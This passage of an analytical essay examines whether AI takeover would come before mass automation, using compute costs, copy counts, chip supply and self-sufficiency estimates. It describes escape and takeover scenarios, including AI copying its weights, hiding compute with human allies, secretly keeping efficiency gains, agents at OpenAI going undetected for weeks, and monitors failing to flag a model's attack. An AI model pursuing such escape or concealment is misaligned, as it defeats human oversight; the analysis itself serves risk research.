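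The need for chips also limits what a thief gains from stealing a model's weights, as Ord argued. If chips account for 90% of the $216 million and the developer's charge for the model makes up the other 10%, the theft would save $21.6 million and leave a bill of $194.4 million. An AI system that copied its own weights to outside machines would face the same bill.

Heavy use might also attract attention, but in a recent case at OpenAI it didn't quickly reveal what the agents were doing. According to OpenAI's timeline, one agent first messaged others on May 12. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, and on July 4 the agents used an internal service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI fixed the security problems it knew about, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, but its security leaders still didn't understand what the agents had been doing. An alert on July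 19, 68 days after the first message, led OpenAI to discover the activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Cotra says the agents weren't trying hard to hide from people and thinks future ones could hide better.

It is also hard to say what counts as heavy token use inside an AI company. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's top user uses about 100 billion tokens a month. That would be enough for 1,000 full-length runs of AISI's simulated attack.

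Monitoring what agents do, rather than how much computing they use, has had mixed results. Crosley describes a July exercise in which AISI had a frontier model look for weaknesses in a replica of AISI's research platform. The model found a five-step attack route for under £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the model's activity, while a more advanced one correctly flagged some of its aggressive behavior as abnormal.

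## How many AI copies would a takeover need?

High running costs do little to protect people from an AI takeover unless it needs a great many copies. Writers who think AI could take over have defended both the view that it would need many copies and the view that it would need only a few.

### The argument from numbers

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if all of them tried to. He thought they could, because there might be so many of them. Training a system takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI would have enough chips to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing that trained the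 system could then run it for:

10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That would let several hundred million copies work for a year each, which Karnofsky compared to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He expected the copies to earn money, rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, so there might soon be billions of them.

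Karnofsky took both inputs from a report in which Cotra estimated AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the human brain, and adjusted them for a system that arrives around 2036. He assumed that running the system takes a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate, and that training it takes about ten times the computing that the report expected to be available that year. With the central estimate for running the system, the computing used for training would be enough for about 30 million years of work.

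Real training runs are still far smaller. The largest known run, which trained Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, that equals about 160,000 years of work, or 1/2,000 of Karnofsky's figure. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach 10³⁰ operations a little under five years after Grok 4.

Other forecasts also give large numbers. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects that the "millions" of copies a developer could run by about 2027 would each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and thinks they would have a "fairly good shot" at taking over if they chose to. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write,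 projects that a leading company will run about a million superhuman copies by the end of 2027. These copies would think 50 times as fast as people and use only 6% of the company's computing. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, argue that a lab whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold.

All of these figures depend on how much computing it takes to do a person's work, and estimates of that differ enormously. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the tasks its models could already do. GPT-5 was generating roughly 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, so by this measure GPT-5's output matched the thinking of about 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for each hour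 of human work, which lowers the number to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Starting from the brain's estimated computing power, which is closer to Karnofsky's method, gives only about 100,000 digital workers.

In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies create most of the copies because running them is profitable. The copies spread through the economy, perhaps operating robots and weapons, and mostly behave well until they have a chance to act together. Employers would already be replacing workers with AI this cheap, so the argument from numbers suggests that mass automation would come before a takeover.

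### How price limits the number of copies

Ord responds to such predictions by arguing that inference scaling reduces the number of AI copies that can run. If each task took 100 times more inference, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would become 3 million, and with 10,000 times more, there would be 30,000.

Improving AI through larger training runs had the opposite effect. In the appendix to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord explains that developers usually divide an increase in training compute between a larger model and more data. If they train with 100 times as many chips, the model becomes about 10 times larger and each copy needs about 10 times as many chips, so they can run about 10 times as many copies as before. If they instead use 100 times more inference per copy on the chips they already have, they can run only a hundredth as many.

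The price of a copy gives a rough idea of how many chips it occupies:

chips per copy = chip rental cost per hour of work ÷ rental price of one chip per hour

If a copy that works at human pace costs $1,000 an hour in chip rental, and a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the copy occupies 400 chips. A cluster of 400,000 chips can run 1,000 such copies at once, however much money its owner has.

Both the rental price and the size of the largest clusters have risen since those figures were typical. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a market price of $2.82 an hour for Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit. The largest known AI data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. The table shows how many copies this data center could run if it did nothing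 else. The last column adjusts for working hours, since a copy can work 8,760 hours a year and a full-time employee works about 2,000.

| Chip rental per human-equivalent hour | H100s per copy | Copies on 700,000 H100s | Full-time workers who would do as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 3.5 | 197,000 | 865,000 |
| $100 | 35 | 19,700 | 86,500 |
| $1,000 | 355 | 1,970 | 8,650 |
| $10,000 | 3,550 | 197 | 865 |

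Rental prices depend on the seller. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median list price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 without a long commitment in November 2026. If the system needs 355 chips, each hour of its work costs $1,390 at that price, and the data center still has room for only 1,970 copies. Assuming that a copy uses as many chips as $1,000 an hour can rent would give 255 chips per copy and room for about 2,700 copies, but a higher price doesn't reduce the number of chips the system needs.

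Epoch AI counted 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, about 40% of all AI computing power, so the world total was equivalent to about 8.5 million such chips. SemiAnalysis puts the price of the B200, a chip of the same generation, at $3.68 an hour. At that price, all the world's AI chips would rent for about $31 million an hour, enough for 31,000 copies at $1,000 an hour each. A takeover attempt with 100 copies would use about 0.3% of the world's AI computing power.

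If each copy cost $50 an hour to run, about what the average US employee costs, the same chips could run about 630,000 copies, which could do the work of 2.7 million full-time workers. That is a small part of one large country's workforce, so a shortage of chips could hold back mass automation even after AI costs no more than people. The shortage would ease as the stock of chips grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, and another tripling would raise the total to the equivalent of about 8 million workers.

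Current models use far fewer chips than this. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026) estimates that AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the best models, or billions using efficient open models. If a dangerous system needed 1,000 times as much memory per agent as the best models, the same chips could run 33,000 to 171,000 copies of it.

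Even an organization with enough money may not be able to get the chips. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In November, Sarı found that sellers marked only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings as available, although the listings do not show how many chips are available.

### The case for a few copies

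Karnofsky also considers what might happen if, contrary to his main scenario, people limited human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computing. He quotes Carl Shulman's description of that world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." Anyone who obtained enough chips could create many AIs, and those AIs could do research and earn money to pay for more. Karnofsky suggests that a single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and make money. To everyone else, this might look like an investment firm renting servers.

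Shulman's scenario begins with a few copies and ends with a great many, so it depends on how much each copy costs to run. An AI too expensive to replace workers could not pay for more copies by working, so the scenario fits best in a world where AI is already cheap but laws or caution keep it off the market. Takeover could come before mass automation in such a world, but high running costs would not be the reason.

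A stronger argument that a small number of copies could be enough is based on skill. Karnofsky summarizes the version in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines a system with "cognitive superpowers" that could design better AI, break into software around the world, manipulate people, quickly build up wealth and invent weapons that overpower armies. It would not attempt a takeover that people were likely to detect and stop. If a copy can do things that no group of people can do, comparing the number of copies with the size of a population is of little use in judging whether they could take over. For example, a thousand average chess players who discuss every move will still lose to a good chess program.

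*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a fictional story about an AI called Sable. Sable escapes from the company that developed it, obtains money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease that makes people more dependent on AI. It succeeds through planning and secrecy, and relies on human workers until machines can replace them. The story illustrates how a takeover might work without a large number of copies, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a system with Sable's abilities or that the plan would succeed.

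AISI's simulated network attack took one copy of Mythos Preview, and the Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents. Neither case indicates how many copies it would take to defeat a government that fought back.

### The case against a few copies

If each copy is only as able as a skilled person, 100 copies do about as much work in 90 days as 108 full-time employees do in a year. Intelligence agencies, criminal groups and large companies employ far more skilled people than that, and none of them has come close to controlling the world. Anyone who argues that 100 human-level copies could take over needs to explain why they would do so much better.

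Copies have some advantages over a human team. They do not sleep, they can exchange complete records of their work, and they may all pursue the same goal, so a conspiracy among them might be less likely to fall apart. But copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a trick or safeguard that stops one will probably stop the others, while a human team may include someone who sees the problem.

Small groups have sometimes seized governments, usually because they already had power over others. Officers who lead a coup, for example, already command soldiers. An AI system could have similar power if it controlled a company's computers, had the trust of its executives or operated weapons for an army. With enough of that power, a few human-level copies might be sufficient for a takeover. But people would have to give AI those responsibilities first, and they are more likely to do so once AI is cheap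 and widely used.

Running costs matter again when an AI grows from a few copies to many. If each copy costs $1,000 an hour, 100,000 copies need about 35 million H100s, or 50 times as many as New Carlisle has. Even 100 such copies would be hard to hide outside a developer's own data centers. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could set up a secret "headquarters" on property that officially belongs to human allies. New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion, or 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100. At the same rates, a headquarters for 100 copies would need about 56 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes use, and cost $1.8 billion to build. If each copy cost $10 an hour, the headquarters would need only about half a megawatt, which an ordinary commercial building could supply.

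A takeover-capable system might avoid this problem by finding ways to run itself more cheaply. Karnofsky expects this kind of AI research to produce a feedback loop, in which greater efficiency allows more copies, which then find further improvements. If a developer received the improvements, it would pass at least some of the savings on to customers, and employers could soon afford the system too. But a system that kept them secret could run many copies while employers still faced the old price. This is one of the few ways a takeover that depends on large numbers of copies could still come before mass automation.

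### Trading quality, speed and number

The number of copies that an attempt needs depends on how good and how fast each one is. Chips can provide more of any of these qualities, but extra copies are a poor replacement for speed when work has to happen in order. Suppose a project would take one copy 1,000 days, and some of its steps cannot begin until others finish. The rest divides evenly among the copies, so the project takes:

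days needed = days of work that must happen in order + remaining days ÷ number of copies

| Copies | 100 days must happen in order | 1 day must happen in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 days | 1,000 days |
| 100 | 109 days | 11 days |
| 10,000 | 100 days | 1.1 days |
| 1 million | 100 days | 1 day |

When 100 days of the work must happen in order, a million copies finish only nine days sooner than 100 copies. Making each of the 100 copies ten times as fast cuts the time from 109 days to 11. The formula leaves out the effort of dividing the work and combining the results. Epoch AI points to this as a reason why even millions of automated researchers might speed up AI progress less than some people expect. Limits on dividing work weaken the argument from numbers, and also mean that someone with only a few copies is at less of a disadvantage.

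Amodei notes that a fast AI system may have to wait for the physical world or for the software it uses. A copy that thinks 100 times as fast as a biologist still has to wait for cells to grow, and a copy trying to persuade an official has to wait for the official to read and reply. But a fast copy could hold many conversations at once, so waiting limits how quickly it finishes a task more than how much it gets done.

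Inference scaling lets an owner run fewer copies that each do better work. Chips that can run 10,000 ordinary copies could instead run 100 copies with 100 times as much inference each. Ord writes that extra inference helps most when the system can check its answer, as in mathematics and programming, and when people would need a long time to do the task. Finding software flaws fits that description well, but winning someone's trust or guessing whether a security team has become suspicious does not, because the system learns whether it was right only after acting. A system that used its chips this way might be far better than people at hacking without being much better at the other tasks a takeover requires.

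The copies also do not all have to run the same model. A few copies of a very expensive model could make the plans, while thousands of copies of a cheap one do routine work such as writing messages and watching for alarms. The price of an adequate model would then matter more than the price of the best one. But a cheap model that could do this routine work reliably could also do much of the same work for employers.

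### Could AI survive without people?

After taking control, an AI system would still need worn-out chips replaced and power stations repaired, which people do today. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) proposed self-sufficiency as the milestone at which AI would no longer need people. An AI population is self-sufficient if its chips, power supply, factories and robots would let it keep making more copies indefinitely after every human suddenly died. AI that killed everyone before reaching this milestone would also destroy itself.

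According to Cotra, self-sufficient AI systems would have to operate robots that maintain the electricity supply and the buildings that house the chips. They could at first make room for more copies by improving their software, but further growth would require mining quartz, turning it into silicon, making chips and building power plants. They would also have to find new materials when the old ones ran short, and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms. AI capable of all this would still not be self-sufficient if people had never put it in charge of enough machinery.

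In January 2026 Cotra thought that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

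Much of the disagreement concerns robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these are not very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main reason is the AI that controls them, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. A human body can also work for decades, while a robot might need repairs after a few days. He expects that making 100 million to a billion cheap, reliable robots will take another 10 to 20 years after someone builds a good prototype.

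Lee's main evidence is how slowly robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's small delivery robots working well on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Waymo's driverless taxis work, but he expects it to be years before most taxis are driverless. Cotra replied that cognitive ability was the main obstacle for self-driving cars too. If she is right, general improvements in AI could speed up many kinds of physical work at the same time. She also thinks AI might avoid needing humanoid robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

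Lee also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it needed. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, he said, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there, because much of the expertise is in people's heads. Cotra thinks that companies will train AI on that expertise because automating the work would be profitable, and that more general systems could learn the rest through reading and experiment. They agreed that the number of humanoid robots, their abilities, and what they cost to make and repair would settle much of the dispute.

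### How many people would AI still need?

Full self-sufficiency would come late, and Cotra expects weaker milestones to be more useful to policymakers. One such measure is how many people AI needs to keep itself going, which she guesses is tens of millions today. She asked Lee to imagine an AI population that relied on a thousand unskilled workers, who wore cameras and earpieces and did whatever the AI told them. Lee agreed that this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people were willing to take part. But he thought it would need far more than a thousand, perhaps tens of millions.

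Lee's reason was that the work is spread all over the world. Robots might do 99% of a job, but someone has to be there for the other 1%, whether at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole. The number of people needed matters for takeover because an AI that needed tens of millions would need the cooperation of whole countries. Cotra said that if that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing people could be enough.

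In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined milestones by what would happen to output if people or machines disappeared.

| Milestone | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines can produce something with no people | Without people, output falls to 2 |
| Parity | Losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people | Without people, output falls to 40; without AI, to 30 |
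| Supremacy | Output would rise if people left | Without people, output rises to 105 |

Cotra applies these milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and expects it to get there within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy might follow within a year. The resulting systems could then learn to run production, where progress would mostly depend on installing AI and building enough robots. Adequacy does not require AI to be cheap, since the factory in the example would still count if its two units were extremely expensive to produce. Cotra writes that taking over the world would be trivial for AI by the time it reached supremacy in production.

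### What replaces the wage

In Restrepo's model, a wage depends on how much computing it would take to replace the worker. An AI that controlled the chips would not have to pay anyone or sell its work for less than a person charges. Its supply of computing, energy and machinery would limit what it could do. If it used a lot of computing for each hour of work, it might still be unable to replace its chips before they wore out.

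Suppose that a copy uses *c* chips, that a chip lasts *L* hours, and that making and installing a new chip takes *W* human-equivalent hours of work, including the mining and manufacturing behind it. While its chips last, the copy can do *L* hours of work, and replacing those chips takes *c* × *W* hours. The AI population can sustain itself without people only if:

*c* × *W* < *L*

New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 per H100 would pay for about 1,000 hours of work at the average US compensation cost of $49.46 an hour, which gives a very rough value for *W*. If a chip lasts five years, or 43,800 hours, each copy can use at most about 44 chips, which currently rent for about $124 an hour. A copy that cost $1,000 an hour would use 355 chips, and replacing them would take 355,000 hours of work, about eight times what the copy could do before they wore out.

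The limit could be much higher than $124. Chip makers' profits account for part of the $50,000, so the work behind each chip may be well under 1,000 hours, and cheaper models could do much of it. But the calculation also leaves out the cost of building and repairing robots, which would lower the limit. Even if the limit is several times higher, an AI that costs thousands of dollars an hour could not sustain itself without people. A takeover could therefore end in human extinction only if AI became much cheaper, either before the attempt or while the system used human workers to keep running.

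### A takeover that keeps people at work

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. If people still made the chips and ran the power stations, AI would not have to do the 1,000 hours of work behind each chip. It would need only enough copies to gain control and keep it.

Keeping control could still take a lot of computing if AI directed everyone's work in detail. If it needed 10 million workers and one copy could direct 100 of them, it would need 100,000 copies. If each copy cost $1,000 an hour to run, together they would need about 35 million H100s. At $10 an hour, they would need 355,000, half of what New Carlisle has. Lee doubts that people would put up with being directed like this, and if they resisted, AI would need even more copies to watch for resistance.

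A takeover would need far fewer AI copies if control were less direct. Governments rule millions of people without watching each one, by paying officials, police officers and managers to pass on and enforce orders. An AI that controlled a government could keep using those staff, and many of them might not know that their orders came from an AI.

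## Would dangerous AI come before cheap AI, and by how long?

A few copies of an AI that costs more to run than human workers can attempt a takeover only if someone is already running that AI. An employer who wants to save on wages has no reason to run it, but researchers and AI developers might if it can produce something that people can't.

### Who pays for AI that costs more than people?

OpenAI's preview of o3 solved ARC puzzles at up to 900 times a person's price, which made sense only as a demonstration. More recent spending in mathematics has bought answers that people wanted. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalog of Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered important and difficult. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets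 a program check every step, and can use up to $300 and 72 hours on each problem.

Four of the five models that Epoch AI tested solved none of the problems. The fifth, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two, for $218 and $247. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets. Over all its attempts, Astra solved five problems and used more than $220,000 worth of computing, or about $44,000 per problem solved. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, and failed attempts accounted for more than 97% of the spending.

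A mathematician might not have been cheaper. At the $54 an hour that GDPval's professionals earned, $44,000 pays for about five months of full-time work. Bloom chose only problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and a mathematician could easily spend five months on one and fail. So the test is good evidence that people will pay for rare results, but weak evidence that they will pay more than human labor costs.

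Astra's results also fit METR's finding that agents usually either do a task cheaply or cannot do it at all. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, at $47 to $271 per attempt, and another in all four. It failed all 172 attempts on 63 other problems. On only three problems did it succeed in some attempts and fail in others. For there to be a long period of capable but expensive AI, there would have to be many more problems that AI solves only some of the time.

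AI developers spend similar amounts on their own research. According to Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens using Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography. OpenAI used an internal version of Astra to solve ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade, and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. If it solved one problem in 20, each solution would have cost up to $40,000, close to Epoch AI's figure.

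Zvi adds in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that a full price would include failed attempts and some of the cost of developing Astra. He also quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who asked what the same money would have achieved if spent on human mathematicians. Mathematicians are few and most also teach, so extra money might not produce many more proofs in the short term. If so, a buyer who wants a proof soon can't compare the price of AI with a wage, because nobody is available to hire at that wage.

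Ordinary customers also pay extra for more inference. Ord notes that OpenAI charges ten times more for access to the versions of its models that use the most inference. He expects users to adjust their spending to the task, perhaps using 1,000 times more inference on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple question.

It is less obvious that a developer would run expensive AI to do its own research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of chips for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a DeepMind researcher who guessed that work on the company's Gemini models would go about five times faster with ten times more computing power. AI systems doing research would use the same chips as the experiments, so if their ideas were no better than those of the best human researchers, a company should not run these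 systems at all.

The DeepMind researcher's guess implies that moving a fifth of the experimental chips to AI researchers would slow the work by about 14%. To make up for that, the AI's ideas would have to make the remaining experiments about 17% more productive. This is a modest requirement for AI that is better than people, but AI that only equals people could not meet it.

AI companies already use a lot of AI in research. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $300 for each hour of an eight-hour day, which is more than five times a $54 wage. The $300 is not the price of a human-equivalent hour, because the AI may do the work of several people and OpenAI's own costs are lower than its list prices. But it means that a developer will pay for computing worth several salaries to support one employee.

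These cases suggest that people will run expensive AI mainly for tasks it does better than they do. The second premise of the takeover argument is therefore more plausible for skills such as hacking and AI research, which a takeover would also need, than for bookkeeping.

A developer may also withhold a strong model from employers for reasons other than price. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI used Astra for mathematics before releasing it. Meanwhile, the developer can run as many copies as its chips allow, but most companies can't replace workers with the model, however cheap it is to run.

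### Does a cheaper system usually come first?

Weaker AI might already have transformed the economy by the time a dangerous system appears. Paul Christiano gave the best-known argument for this order in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). In his view, it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will probably build a slightly worse version of extremely intelligent AI first. That version would be almost as useful, so it would have sped up economic growth and changed the balance of military power before the more intelligent one arrived.

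Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, turned the argument into a testable prediction that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with the 3% he took as normal. Growth that fast would be hard to reach unless AI already did a large part of the world's paid work.

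The argument is about ability and usefulness, so applying it to running costs also requires assuming that the slightly worse system is cheaper to run. Inference scaling makes this likely, because the owner of an expensive system can always run it with less inference. On the ARC puzzles, the cheaper setting of the o3 preview cost about 175 times less than the expensive one and scored only 12 percentage points lower. At the same ratio, a system that did its best work for $10,000 an hour would do slightly worse work for $57 an hour, about what many professionals cost.

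The drop in quality can be larger. On the mathematics test in OpenAI's o1 charts, using 100 times less inference lowered the score from about 80% to 20%. If the abilities that matter for takeover drop as sharply with less inference, the cheap version of a dangerous system may be of little use to employers.

Yudkowsky criticized Christiano's essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of an online discussion. He argued that a small difference in ability can make a huge difference in effect. For example, an almost-working version of the first nuclear reactor existed only an hour before the working one. He applied the same reasoning to deception. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would wait because it would expect people to catch it, while an AI that could hide everything would act.

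Most paid work has no such threshold, since an employer can use a system that handles 95% of invoices correctly and have a person deal with the rest. AI might therefore become useful gradually but dangerous suddenly, which on its own would put automation first. Yudkowsky expects danger to come first because he thinks regulation and reluctance will prevent weaker AI from having much effect on the economy. He argues that AI that designed vaccines faster would change little, because scientists can already design one in a day and most of the remaining time goes on bureaucracy. He expects economic growth to stay on its usual trend until the world "ends abruptly".

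The two men therefore disagree mainly about how widely companies will use weaker AI. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also predicts enormous economic change before AI threatens human survival, unless nobody puts the earlier systems to practical use. Companies have adopted weaker AI quickly since 2018, as Christiano's argument would suggest, but the world economy is growing far more slowly than 19% a year. Christiano himself puts the chance of a fast takeoff, in which AI changes the world suddenly, at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

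### How long would the gap last?

Suppose the first takeover-capable AI costs 20 times as much as a worker for the same amount of work, or $1,000 an hour compared with $50. If the cost falls fivefold a year, it will be four times the wage after one year and 0.8 times the wage after two. So the AI will cost the same as the worker a little before the end of the second year. The general formula is:

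years until cost parity = ln(starting cost ÷ wage) ÷ ln(yearly decline factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the decline factor is 5 if the cost falls fivefold a year. The table gives the result in years for other starting costs and rates of decline.

| Starting cost compared with the wage | Falls 3-fold a year | Falls 5-fold a year | Falls 10-fold a year | Falls 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
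| 2 times | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 20 times | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 100 times | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 times | 8.4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

If costs fall tenfold a year, making the first system ten times as expensive adds only one year to the gap. Even a system at Muehlhauser's limit of 10,000 times the wage would cost no more than a worker after four years.

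The rate of decline matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. Most estimates for a fixed test score are between about 5-fold and 13-fold a year, but Zhu's figure of 40% a year is only 1.7-fold. At that rate, a system that started at 20 times the human wage would take almost six years to match it. Roodman and Bye found a yearly decline of 75-fold for a new level of performance and 4.7-fold two years later. If the decline slows evenly between those rates and then stays at 4.7-fold, the same system would take only about ten months, and one that started at 1,000 times the wage would take 2.7 years.

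The formula uses the ratio of the AI's cost to a person's, so the gap can be short even when the AI's price is high. The $50,000 web interface in Epoch AI's example would cost $24,000 to copy if an engineer at $120 an hour needed 200 hours. AI would match that price in four to six months if its costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year. If the engineer needed only 20 hours, AI would take 1.3 to 1.9 years.

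An AI that costs as much per hour as a human expert may still be too expensive if people have to check its work. In the GDPval example, the most that computing could cost was about $6 for each hour of the expert's work at a 39% success rate, and about $27 at 80%. If costs fall tenfold a year, a system that starts at $1,000 an hour reaches the expert's $54 wage in 1.3 years, $27 in 1.6 years and $6 in 2.2 years. Checking could therefore add up to a year to the gap, or less if the system became more reliable in the meantime.

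### What would shorten or lengthen the gap?

AI that did AI research could make costs fall much faster, through the feedback loop that Karnofsky expected. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the number of models that a given set of chips can run has grown more than threefold a year, and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, estimated that AI systems doing the research would most likely fit three years of progress into one. Three years of threefold improvement in a single year would be a 27-fold gain. A system that initially cost 20 times the human wage would then match it in 0.9 years instead of 2.7.

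This speed-up would continue only if doubling the research effort at least doubled the quality of the algorithms. 80,000 Hours reports that estimates from past research leave it uncertain whether this holds, with a good chance that it does. Inference Magazine argues that chips for experiments could also run short.

Scarce chips would lengthen the gap by raising the price of computing. If chip rents doubled every year, the cost of a task would fall 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, and the gap for a system that started at 20 times the wage would grow from 1.9 to 3.3 years. Successful AI could cause such a shortage. 80,000 Hours calculates that a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour if it did the work of a professional. A sudden rise in rents from $2 to $20 would add 1.4 years to the gap if costs then fell fivefold a year. Chip makers would build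 more, but that takes time.

Wages might rise too. According to 80,000 Hours, early automation would cause a wage boom, because the jobs that AI could not yet do would become bottlenecks for everything else. If the wage for some job doubled just before AI learned to do it, and AI running costs were falling fivefold each year, employers would break even about five months sooner.

Even after AI becomes cheaper than workers, employers need time to adopt it. Inference Magazine notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the US economy until 1920. Computers took 30 years to reach half of American households. AI that needs no new wiring or machinery should spread faster than electricity did, but a delay of even five years would be longer than most of the gaps in the table. Slow adoption could therefore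 delay mass automation more than high running costs would.

### When would cheap AI come first?

So far the calculation has assumed that employers need the same AI that a takeover does. They don't. Many jobs require less ability than overpowering governments does, so AI able to do most office work could appear years earlier. The order then depends on whether that AI becomes cheap before a takeover-capable system appears:

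years by which danger comes first = years for office-work AI to reach cost parity − years by which office-work AI appears earlier

A negative result means that cheap office-work AI comes first. Each table entry shows which kind of AI comes first and by how many years, assuming that costs fall fivefold a year.

| Cost of office-work AI when it appears | Appears at the same time as takeover-capable AI | Appears 6 months earlier | Appears 2 years earlier | Appears 4 years earlier |
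|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the wage | No gap | Cheap, 0.5 | Cheap, 2.0 | Cheap, 4.0 |
| 10 times the wage | Dangerous, 1.4 | Dangerous, 0.9 | Cheap, 0.6 | Cheap, 2.6 |
| 100 times the wage | Dangerous, 2.9 | Dangerous, 2.4 | Dangerous, 0.9 | Cheap, 1.1 |
| 1,000 times the wage | Dangerous, 4.3 | Dangerous, 3.8 | Dangerous, 2.3 | Dangerous, 0.3 |

Most measurements so far suggest that AI may cost less than people when it first becomes able to do their jobs. GPT-5's attempts at GDPval tasks cost 11 cents for each hour the tasks would take a person, and Mythos Preview's first complete network attacks cost about as much per hour as a skilled employee. If dangerous systems follow the same pattern, running costs will not delay automation, and takeover could come before it only if adoption is slow or release is restricted.

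Narrow tools could also displace many people before any AI is dangerous. A company can replace the staff who answer routine emails with a system that is incapable of planning a takeover. Suppose AI able to do 30% of paid work appears four years before takeover-capable AI, initially costs 20 times the human wage, and becomes five times cheaper each year. It matches the wage after 1.9 years, so employers have about two years to replace workers on a large scale before a takeover is possible. In this example, the strong form of the argument fails because of the objection that Kokotajlo tried to answer.

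A takeover might also require AI much more capable than the best people. Cheap human-level AI would then have more time to spread before any system became dangerous. How much more would depend on how quickly developers could get from human-level AI to that higher level.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, forecast part of this sequence in a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website. In early 2025 he thought there was an even chance that, by January 2030, AI would help an AI company as much as having all its human researchers work ten times faster. His median forecast was that AI capable of automating virtually all remote work would follow 1.5 years after that point. Systems that made an immediate takeover "very plausible", if nobody took countermeasures, would follow two years after the same point, half a year later than the remote-work forecast.

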